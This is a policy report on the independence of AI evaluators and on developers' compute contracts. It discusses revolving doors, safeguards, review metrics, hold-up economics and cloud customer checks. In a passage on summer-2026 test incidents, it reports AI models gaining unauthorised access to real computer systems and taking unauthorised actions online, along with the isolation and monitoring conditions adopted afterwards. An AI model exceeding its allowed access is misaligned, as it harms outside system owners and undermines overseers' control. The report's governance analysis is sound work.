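The clearest sign of harm comes from patent examiners. Naked Capitalism's *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (2018), a reprint of a column by two economists, reports that US examiners granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the quality of patents fell as a result. In the full study, much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired the examiners but didn't, which suggests that the hope of a job can be enough to make an inspector lenient.

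The evidence on bank regulators is different. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied more than 35,000 careers and found that more regulators left when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks were paying for people who understood the rules. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, they should leave most often when enforcement is light. According to PBS, the economists warn that closing the revolving door would make it harder for agencies to hire good people.

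The patent evidence is more direct because it follows individual examiners' decisions about particular firms, while Lucca and colleagues compared worker flows across states and over time. AI evaluators are also more like patent examiners than bank regulators, who rarely decide anything alone, because they work in small teams where one person can greatly influence the wording. But a developer that wants to avoid accidents has a good reason to hire the strictest evaluator it can find.

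Hiring from industry seems less worrying. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (2023) covers the boards of national bank supervisors, where 40% of executives had once worked in finance. Appointing them generally had no measurable effect on banks' capital or growth, though their former employers' share prices rose briefly.

### Four safeguards compared

Each of the usual safeguards blocks some of the routes by which an evaluator's judgement drifts and leaves others open.

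| Safeguard | Route it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating staff | Shared outlook and personal ties | Money, access and career hopes | Lost knowledge of the company |
| Cooling-off period | Careers, for jobs soon after an evaluation | Hope of a job later or at a rival | Harder recruitment |
| Second reviewer | Shared outlook; information the company selected, if she gathers her own | Money and access, if both reviewers need the same client | Scarce experts do some work twice |
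| Separated teams | Money and access, if those who negotiate them have no say over findings | Career hopes | The people who write the verdict know less at first hand |

Five years between rotations would be too long in AI. METR's *Updates* show that it became a standalone organisation only in December 2023. A team of six could instead replace its two longest-serving members every six months. Each person would then stay for 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least six months on the team. Those who leave shouldn't go straight to a rival developer, because they would take fresh secrets with them. They could first spend some months testing public models.

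US law bars senior bank examiners from working for the bank they examined until one year after they leave the government. *Risk in the banking sector*, from the German economic research institute IWH, proposes that bankers wait at least two years before joining a supervisor's executive board. For AI evaluators, a one-year ban on joining the evaluated company is probably enough, applied only to those who led the evaluation. A longer or wider ban would discourage the people evaluators most need to recruit. The patent evidence also suggests that anyone who starts talking to a client about a job should leave the evaluation that day.

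A second reviewer is most useful if she comes from another organisation. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks in the United States at fixed intervals, whatever the bank's condition. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) found that federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Supervisors' hopes of a job at a bank didn't explain the difference. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Replacing one state supervisor with another would not have revealed the difference, because they had the same outlook.

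One disagreement between two evaluators proves little, because some people are stricter than others. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Noisy Experts?* that an examiner's identity partly predicted a bank's rating, even among banks in the same financial condition. A governing body should therefore compare two evaluators on several models before it concludes that one has become more lenient.

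The second reviewer should also write her own opinion instead of editing the first one. If both opinions stay on file, anyone who softens a finding has to do so openly. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, examiners described managers who overrode their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Beim criticised this kind of vetting in New York.

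Evaluators can divide work between separate teams to try to keep the advantages of familiarity. The European Central Bank's supervision chief, Nouy, explained in a 2017 letter, *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint Supervisory Team coordinators*, that the ECB generally chooses a coordinator for each supervisory team who does not come from the supervised bank's home country. An AI evaluator could let its embedded staff gather the evidence while colleagues who have never worked with the developer write the conclusions. An evaluator with only ten employees can't do this alone, but it could borrow a reviewer from another organisation.

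### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Evaluators hold secrets that attackers want. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key in March that let them use public AI models on METR's account. Over three weeks they spent about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal use is large and erratic, and partly because the credits had no spending limit and produced no bill. The lack of a limit or a bill is a drawback of free credits even for an evaluator that could afford to pay.

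In May, attackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models probed METR's public systems. In another incident, an independent researcher found and reported that METR had accidentally left some confidential model output accessible to outsiders. METR believes the attackers obtained no confidential data in either incident.

METR responded well on the whole. It told the affected developer about the March theft, had a security firm check its findings, and hired a security lead. But it took more than five months to publish an account of that theft, and it showed the draft to several AI companies first, which led to minor changes in wording. Evaluators who want developers to disclose incidents quickly should set themselves a deadline too. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, a common security credential that covers the design of an organisation's controls on one date. A governing body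 should ask for Type II, which covers whether the controls worked over several months.

Other failures in summer 2026 affected people outside the AI industry. On 30 July Anthropic reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator's test environment should have been sealed off from the internet, but an error had left it connected. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test in which the evaluators had deliberately given it internet access.

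Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) describes the conditions for resuming them. For the riskiest tests, evaluators must isolate the model, check the isolation before they begin, and tell the model exactly what it may and may not do. They must also monitor it throughout and stop the test if it crosses a boundary. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on a single barrier, and it also found faults in its own test environments.

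These conditions are sensible, and the owners of the computers that the models reached would probably want stricter ones. But each developer can write its own rules and decide alone whether an evaluator has broken them, which gives it a respectable reason to exclude an evaluator it dislikes. It would be better to put the conditions in a common standard such as AEF-1, apply them equally to developers' own tests, and let an outside accreditor judge breaches.

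Liability rules should treat careless testing differently from mistaken opinions. An evaluator whose careless test damages a third party's computer should pay for it, and can buy insurance against that risk. But if evaluators had to pay for every danger they missed, a small nonprofit could not survive one bad error, and the rest would qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could use them. Evaluators that face no liability, however, have less reason to be careful. A reasonable compromise is to hold them liable for missed dangers, up to a fixed limit, when they fail to follow accepted methods. That would fit the safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose, but courts would first need accepted methods to refer to.

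### Inspecting the inspectors

Accreditation checks an evaluator at the start, when its staff are new and it has few clients. Catching later drift requires repeat reviews. Other evaluators are the easiest reviewers to arrange because they already understand the work, but they may be lenient if they expect to review each other in turn. Financial auditing provides an example. Deloitte reviewed and approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls in late 2001, and the result was released weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. AI evaluators often work together, so peer review suits them better for improving methods than for discipline.

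In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not because their governments refused access. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The prospect of inspection alone may have changed their behaviour.

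Evaluators also need safeguards against losing their independence over time. KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, so it could revise the files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A cooling-off period before the board's staff could join audit firms would have made this harder, although one of the leakers still worked at the board at the time.

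An inspector also needs the power to enforce its recommendations. The GAO, which audits US government agencies for Congress, can embarrass an agency but can't compel it to act. In 2020 it made four recommendations to the FDIC about the risk of capture, including one to record where departing examiners go to work, according to Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision*. In 2024 the GAO found that the FDIC did not rotate certain case managers, who oversee the examination of individual banks. Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026) reports that the GAO was still asking for this rotation in June.

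A small separate body would be a better choice than AISI or CAISI to inspect AI evaluators, because both do evaluations themselves and one of the summer's incidents was AISI's. The field is small enough that this body could visit every important evaluator each year, check a sample of its reports against the raw evidence, and examine its security and conflicts of interest.

Such a body would have to start by collecting basic facts that were mostly missing from the 20 evaluation reports *Audit Cards* reviewed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.35 for describing access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a relationship is getting better or worse.

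### A yearly review sheet

A governing body can track most of the drift with six metrics. The warning levels below are rough starting points, because nobody yet has the data to set them properly.

| Sign | How to measure it | When to ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest client's share of income | Fees plus credits at list price, divided by all income counted the same way | Above 30% |
| Days of access | Working days with everything the contract promised | Below 20, or fewer than last year for a similar model |
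| Share of requests refused | Refusals, partial answers and answers that came too late, divided by all requests | Above 10%, or a sharp fall in the number of requests |
| Share of evidence redacted | Items of evidence in the full report that are missing from the public one | Above 25%, or any main conclusion that depends on a missing item |
| Adverse findings answered | Findings that got a written reply within 60 days, with a repair or a reason for disagreeing | Below 80% |
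| Staff hired by clients | Evaluation staff who left for a client, and how long after they last worked on it | Any move within a year |

The evaluator and the developer should fill in the sheet separately, because a disagreement about how many requests the developer refused is itself informative. They should also give the numbers behind each percentage. Otherwise an evaluator could lower the refusal rate by requesting only what it expects to get.

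An invented case shows why the figures are worth collecting. An evaluator tests one developer's models three years running.

| Sign | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's share of income | $1.2m of $4m (30%) | $2.7m of $6m (45%) | $4.8m of $8m (60%) |
| Days of access | 25 | 18 | 12 |
| Requests refused | 2 of 40 (5%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Evidence redacted | 3 of 60 items (5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
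| Adverse findings answered | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Staff hired by the client | 0 of 12 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

An expert who checked any one of the reports would find accurate results, careful wording and an honest list of limitations. In year 2 the developer says that the new model is a modest update, so 18 days should be enough, and it gives a plausible security reason for each refusal. In year 3 a launch is close, and the evaluator agrees to work fast and states openly that the developer has withheld 14 items of evidence.

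The evaluator's log for year 1 records five faults by the twelfth day, and the evaluator found four in the same number of days in year 3. That difference could easily be chance, but the public sees totals of ten, then seven, then four, and concludes that the models are becoming much safer. The evaluator also made fewer requests in year 3 because its staff had stopped asking for training records that they never received.

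Four of the six signs pass their warning levels in year 2, and the employee who left for the client may be a fifth. Each has a possible innocent explanation. The governing body could check these by having a second evaluator, with no ties to the developer, test the saved year 2 model for 25 days. If the second evaluator found eight faults, there would be little to worry about. If it found 15, the governing body should change the team, write a minimum number of days into the contract and help the first evaluator find other sources of income. It should make these changes before year 3, when the first evaluator gets 60% of its income from this client and can hardly afford to turn down another 12-day job.

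## Contracts with compute providers

An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has little bargaining power, but a compute provider usually has a lot, because developers can't train models without chips, and chips are scarce. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

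A provider with no vote at such a developer still has some real authority, because it sets the price, the delivery dates and the order in which customers get new capacity, and decides whether to renew the contract. In January 2026, Microsoft said it gave scarce chips first to its own products, then to its researchers and then to cloud customers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. If chips arrive three months late, a developer may have to shrink or postpone a training run that its board has already approved.

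### The arithmetic of hold-up

The main danger for a developer is hold-up, in which one party to a signed contract uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The amount at risk is the difference between what an investment earns with the current partner and what it would earn with the next best one. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, and the owner's next best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching customers.

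A longer contract helps, but it can't cover everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that whoever owns an asset decides every question about its use that the contract leaves open. A contract for 100,000 chips may not specify which customer waits if only half the chips arrive on time. The cloud provider owns the data centre, so it decides. A developer that expects to lose such disputes will invest less in software for that provider's chips, even where the investment would benefit both. If the developer owned the data centre, this problem would be solved, but the provider would have less reason to invest.

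Suppose, with invented figures, that a project is worth $10 billion to a developer on its present provider's chips but only $6 billion if the developer switches providers, because it would have to rewrite software and would lose time. The developer is better off accepting any new demand that costs it less than $4 billion than switching. If the two companies split that gap evenly, the provider gets up to $2 billion in new concessions, which might be cash, exclusive rights to sell the model, or a say in when the developer releases it.

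Now suppose the developer spends $0.3 billion on keeping its software portable, so that it could run on other chips with little extra work. This cuts the gap from $4 billion to $1 billion and the concession from $2 billion to $0.5 billion, leaving the developer $1.2 billion better off after the cost of portability. These figures assume an even split, but portability pays for itself as long as the provider could otherwise have captured more than a tenth of the $3 billion removed from the gap.

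Moving a developer's work from one provider to another is slow and expensive. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study, gives the example of OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI's public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later. Switching is even harder for developers that use chips designed by Amazon or Google, because each company rents out its chips only through its own cloud.

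PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off the computers Anthropic rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. If a negotiation to avoid the move split that amount evenly, SpaceX could extract $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, or one to two months' rent at the $1.25 billion a month first disclosed for the deal.

Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and wrote its own software to distribute work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This portability makes a threat from any one supplier less serious, but it would help much less in a general shortage, when the other suppliers have no spare capacity to rent out.

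### When the provider is exposed

The example assumes that the provider could immediately rent the same chips to someone else at the same price. A provider that has built data centres for one customer can't count on this. If it would lose $3 billion by finding new customers, a breakdown would hurt both sides, and an even split of everything they save by staying together gives a simple formula:

developer's concession = (developer's loss from parting − provider's loss from parting) ÷ 2

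| Case | Developer's loss | Provider's loss | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tied to the chips, provider can easily find other customers | $4bn | $0 | Developer concedes $2bn |
| Portable software, provider can easily find other customers | $1bn | $0 | Developer concedes $0.5bn |
| Developer tied to the chips, data centres built for one customer | $4bn | $3bn | Developer concedes $0.5bn |
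| Portable software, data centres built for one customer | $1bn | $3bn | Provider concedes $1bn |

In the last case, the developer could demand a lower price, and the provider would be better off agreeing than losing the customer.

Some providers depend heavily on a single customer. The Decoder reported in January that OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial orders. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic.

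How much a provider would lose if a developer stopped paying depends heavily on the hardware. One cloud company in the FTC study noted that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. That is easier with Nvidia's chips, which most developers can use, than with Google's, which fewer customers have software for. Broadcom, which helps to design and produces Google's chips, therefore had to give guarantees to the lenders behind a $63 billion leasing deal with Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, for example, it would owe $9 billion. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion.

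Providers have good reason to want protection. They must order chips and secure power years before the customer starts paying, and the customer may be a young company that has never made an annual profit. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that suppliers also carry the risk that building the capacity will cost more than they expected.

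Compute providers usually protect themselves with a minimum payment that the developer owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. In September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and about 80% of that was either covered by such minimums or impossible to cancel, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. By 10 November Anthropic's total commitments, nearly all for computing, had risen to about $900 billion.

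A minimum payment protects the provider but also strengthens its bargaining position. If the developer in the table's third case owed $2 billion even if it left, leaving would cost the developer $6 billion and the provider only $1 billion, so the concession would rise from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The provider can exploit this only if it can make the service worse without breaking the contract, since a serious breach would normally let the developer stop paying. The definition of a breach may therefore be worth more to the developer than a small discount.

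These commitments can also influence a release decision even when the provider makes no demands. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the hardware arrives, more than twice its annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate. Anthropic would owe about $8.6 billion a month whether or not it had a new model on sale. A board considering a three-month delay for more safety tests will therefore find it harder to give up the revenue from a release.

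### Microsoft at OpenAI

Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI as a supplier than it ever had through OpenAI's board. Under agreements from 2019 and 2021, it could have appointed a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. It never did, and the 2023 agreements removed the right. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes this history.

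When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but Microsoft had almost no direct contact with the board, and the staff's threat to leave also mattered.

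In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in Britain and the United States were examining the companies' partnership. Microsoft didn't need the seat to stay informed, because OpenAI continued to share information and said it would hold regular meetings with its partners.

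The CMA distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy significantly, from de facto control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later told the CMA about Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. The CMA found that compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". It also described a collaboration that OpenAI had planned with a rival of Microsoft, which did not go ahead after OpenAI discussed it with Microsoft.

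But OpenAI had found other investors, signed a deal with Apple and won more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. The finding is credible because the CMA read internal documents from both companies. However, the published version blacks out most of the examples, so outsiders can't judge how often Microsoft used this influence.

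The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership. It could have reviewed Microsoft's acquisition of influence over OpenAI in 2019, but saw no reason to at the time because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When it looked again, the deadline had long passed. A regulator that waits until a developer's dependence is obvious may lose the right to act. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

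Supply contracts don't always create this kind of influence. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral gave Microsoft no material influence over Mistral. The test is whether the arrangement makes the developer so dependent that the other party can affect its commercial policy.

OpenAI has depended less on Microsoft since 2025. Microsoft was its only cloud provider until January of that year, when the arrangement changed to a right of first refusal. OpenAI then had to offer Microsoft any contract for new capacity before going elsewhere. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced a restructuring that ended this right. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The published terms gave Microsoft no board seat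 but allowed it to pursue artificial general intelligence without OpenAI.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the terms again (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. But new products must appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

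Microsoft and OpenAI are now bound more by money than by exclusivity. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion from earlier transactions, which is not additional revenue. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%.

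A licence also lets a provider make its own release decisions. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the test beforehand. A developer's release committee should therefore find out which partners hold a copy of the model and require them to follow its decisions.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

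Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have no ordinary votes there. They hold Class N shares, which have the same economic value as the shares the public can buy but carry no voting rights unless Amazon or Google sells them, in which case the buyer gets the votes. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the voting power on normal matters, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even with ordinary shares, Amazon and Google could not have outvoted the founders on those matters.

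Cloud providers' influence comes from other parts of their relationship with Anthropic. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which collected the customers' payments and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much compute they allocate to it. Amazon and Google also develop rival models. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because providers increasingly saw it as a competitor. A general shortage could also explain the difficulty, so this is weak evidence that any provider held capacity back on purpose.

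Credit can also depend on supply. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's filings describe a loan facility for Anthropic that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This is sensible for Amazon, but a late delivery would leave Anthropic short of both chips and credit. Broadcom's terms are harsher. Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills with notes that normally carry 9% interest, but if its revenue falls short of agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. A supplier could therefore become a much larger shareholder when the developer is already short of revenue.

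The main deals differ more in how they can end than in the votes that come with them.

| Provider and developer | Provider's formal position | Main commitment | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% stake; no board observer since July 2024 | $250bn of extra Azure services | Not published |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Non-voting shares | $110bn by April 2036 | Mostly only after a serious breach |
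| Google and Anthropic | Non-voting shares | $111.1bn by July 2033 | Mostly only after a serious breach |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Investor; voting rights not reported | $31.4bn by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft fails to repair a serious breach |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None reported in these filings | Up to $120.5bn by 2029 | Either side, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The FTC's staff studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. At least one agreement gave the provider advance notice of the developer's important decisions. At least one also prevented the developer from launching a new model on its own service before offering it on the provider's cloud. This launch restriction has a fair commercial purpose, since a provider that invests billions doesn't want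 to get new models later than the developer's own customers do. But it also means the provider's readiness can affect the release date.

The staff removed names from most of these findings, so readers can't match each right to a company. They also stressed that providers had used such rights to very different extents. Their documents end in September 2024, before most of the changes at OpenAI. Both the FTC and the CMA were studying competition, so they had little reason to ask whether a provider had influenced a decision about safety. The reports are good evidence that providers could influence such decisions, but almost no evidence that they have done so.

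### Public and donated compute

In public programmes, the organisations that provide compute usually have little say in who uses it. The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and about two dozen outside partners. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia $30 million in computing and other support. Researchers apply for time, and the agencies lead the review that selects projects. Each donor decides beforehand what to offer, for how long and on what terms.

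This keeps a company from favouring projects that make its products look good, but a project that depends on one company's donation has the same weakness as an evaluator that depends on free credits. If a donor stops giving after a year, researchers who have written their software for its chips must pay for access or start again. The programme could ask donors to commit for the whole length of each project, and reserve some publicly owned capacity for projects that lose their donor.

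EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU and more than 30 countries buy and operate supercomputers, has private members with no vote on its Governing Board. These members are associations of companies and researchers in supercomputing, data and quantum technology. Under the 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, the European Commission holds half the board's votes and the participating countries hold the other half. The private members appoint up to six of the 12 people in a group that advises the board on research.

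This division is sensible because some of the companies in these associations sell the machines that the board buys. The EU amended the regulation in 2026 so that EuroHPC can support AI gigafactories, very large data centres that private investors help fund. The public members still hold the board's votes. But if Grossman and Hart are right, investors who own part of a data centre will have more say in how it operates than an association with seats on an advisory group. Each gigafactory's contract should therefore specify how much computing time is for public use and who allocates it.

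### Clauses that matter

A guarantee of capacity should specify the type and number of chips, the delivery dates and what happens in a shortage. Providers can fairly refuse to promise what they don't control, such as a delivery from Nvidia or a connection to the power grid, but they can still promise to share a shortage in fixed proportions. If a provider receives 70% of the chips it expected, for instance, the developer would get 70% of its order, and the provider could not supply its own products first. After a long delay, the developer should be free to buy elsewhere and deduct the cost from its minimum payment.

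The notice period should be at least as long as the customer would need to move to another provider. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX falls well short of this. Its first fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). By then Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month. Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February, three months before the deal became public. In November he wrote that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. Nobody has reported a notice of cancellation, and SpaceX would lose a very large customer if it cancelled.

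A short notice period also benefits Anthropic, which can leave if prices fall. But if a developer needs nine months to move and gets only three months' notice, it has to run less work for the other six. The contract could let either side end it with 90 days' notice but require the provider to keep supplying a declining share of the service, at the old price, for another six months. The provider would know when each group of chips would become free and could look for new customers in the meantime.

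A provider sometimes has to cut off service at short notice, for example when a model is attacking other people's computers or a court orders it. The contract should list the grounds for cutting off service, such as unpaid bills, illegal use, a serious security threat or an official order. Except in an emergency, the provider should give written reasons and time to fix the problem. In an emergency, it should suspend only the part of the service that causes the danger, and an arbitrator should review the decision within days. Vague grounds such as harm to the provider's reputation are risky when the provider sells a rival model. These limits should still allow the checks that governments may want cloud companies to make on their customers.

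Developers should also negotiate what happens when a board or regulator delays a training run or a release for safety reasons. The contract could let the developer move some of its minimum payment to a later year. The provider would reasonably want to charge a fee for this and limit how often the developer does it. Without such a clause, the developer pays for idle chips during every delay.

The contract should let the developer take its data and model weights elsewhere for a low, fixed charge, because cloud companies often charge for moving data out. The developer should also test whether it can switch by running a small training job with another provider every few months. If it last tried this two years ago, nobody knows what a move would cost, and the $0.3 billion in the invented example may have bought very little.

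A second supplier helps only if it has spare capacity and doesn't depend on the first. Broadcom supplies Anthropic directly and also helps design the chips in Google's data centres, so a problem at Broadcom could affect both sources. Rights of first refusal are also worth resisting, because a rival provider has less reason to prepare a serious offer if the current one can match it.

Anthropic is trying to become more independent through a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the chips itself. This gives Anthropic more control over decisions that a cloud contract would leave to the provider. The plan reduces its exposure to hold-up but adds financial risk, because lease payments under one five-year arrangement total $125.2 billion.

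Limits on the use of confidential information matter most when the provider competes with its customer. A provider needs demand forecasts to build enough data centres, and logs to detect attacks, but some have received much more. FTC staff found that one provider could see its partner's weekly revenue trends and another planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. The contract should let the provider use such information only to run and plan the service, and should require it to withhold the information from staff who develop its models or set prices for rival products. An outside auditor could check the access records once a year.

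The people who approve a compute contract should see every agreement that changes its effect. In May 2026 SpaceX's prospectus described payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and mentioned the 90-day exit, so a careful reader would have known that the deal could end early. It did not disclose that SpaceX had committed itself for only 180 days, which Musk later explained on social media, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*.

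A developer's board could ask for a single list of all the developer's ties to each provider, including shareholdings, loans, guarantees, revenue-sharing agreements, exclusive rights, rights to early information and informal promises. Both companies should sign the list and agree that any promise missing from it is not binding. They could publish a version without prices, which would let evaluators and regulators see whether a provider has a financial reason to want a model released sooner.

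## Asking compute providers to check their customers

A company that rents out thousands of chips knows who is paying for them and for how long. Regulators usually learn this only if the developer tells them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. Two of its writers, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, had already proposed customer checks in 2023, but the full idea comes from this paper.

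The paper's plan for the United States built on an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Researchers have since tested some of the paper's technical claims. The US government has taken up customer checks, but mainly to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips.

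### Four functions

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules.

Securing is the least controversial task, because the customer wants it too. The provider protects the building, hardware and network, while the developer protects its own accounts and data. Heim and colleagues think these protections are enough to stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a state-backed group, so they suggest stricter standards for providers that can host the most advanced models.

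Record keeping means logging who used which chips and when, which providers already do for billing. After an accident, the records could help investigators find out who trained the model involved, and a regulator with legal grounds could ask for details.

Verifying takes more effort. If a customer says it is training several small models, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim or looks more like one large model. It can't check more detailed claims, such as which data went into the model, without seeing the customer's code or data. Secure enclaves like the one in the Gemini test might eventually let customers prove such claims without revealing anything else.

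Enforcement means refusing, slowing or stopping service. Closing an account is technically easy, but a provider can't single out one forbidden model among a customer's jobs without inspecting the jobs. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification because a regulator may have other evidence against a customer, or may prefer a milder penalty than a shutdown.

### What a provider can see

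Compute providers can learn a lot about customers without reading their data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collected most of the following information.

| Observation | What it shows | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as company name, bank details and network addresses | Who is responsible | Front companies or forged documents |
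| Number and type of chips, and the links between them | Whether the customer could train a large model | Spreading the order over several accounts or providers |
| Hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Very hard to falsify, because the bill depends on it |
| Traffic and power use | Whether the work looks like training or like serving users | Adding fake traffic or running less efficiently, at a cost in speed |

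A determined customer can falsify its identity more easily than its bill. But few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider can thoroughly investigate each one and its ultimate owners.

### Adding up one training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks.

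Suppose a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days (720 hours). Each chip can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training runs reach only part of that peak. This example assumes that share, called utilisation, is 40%.

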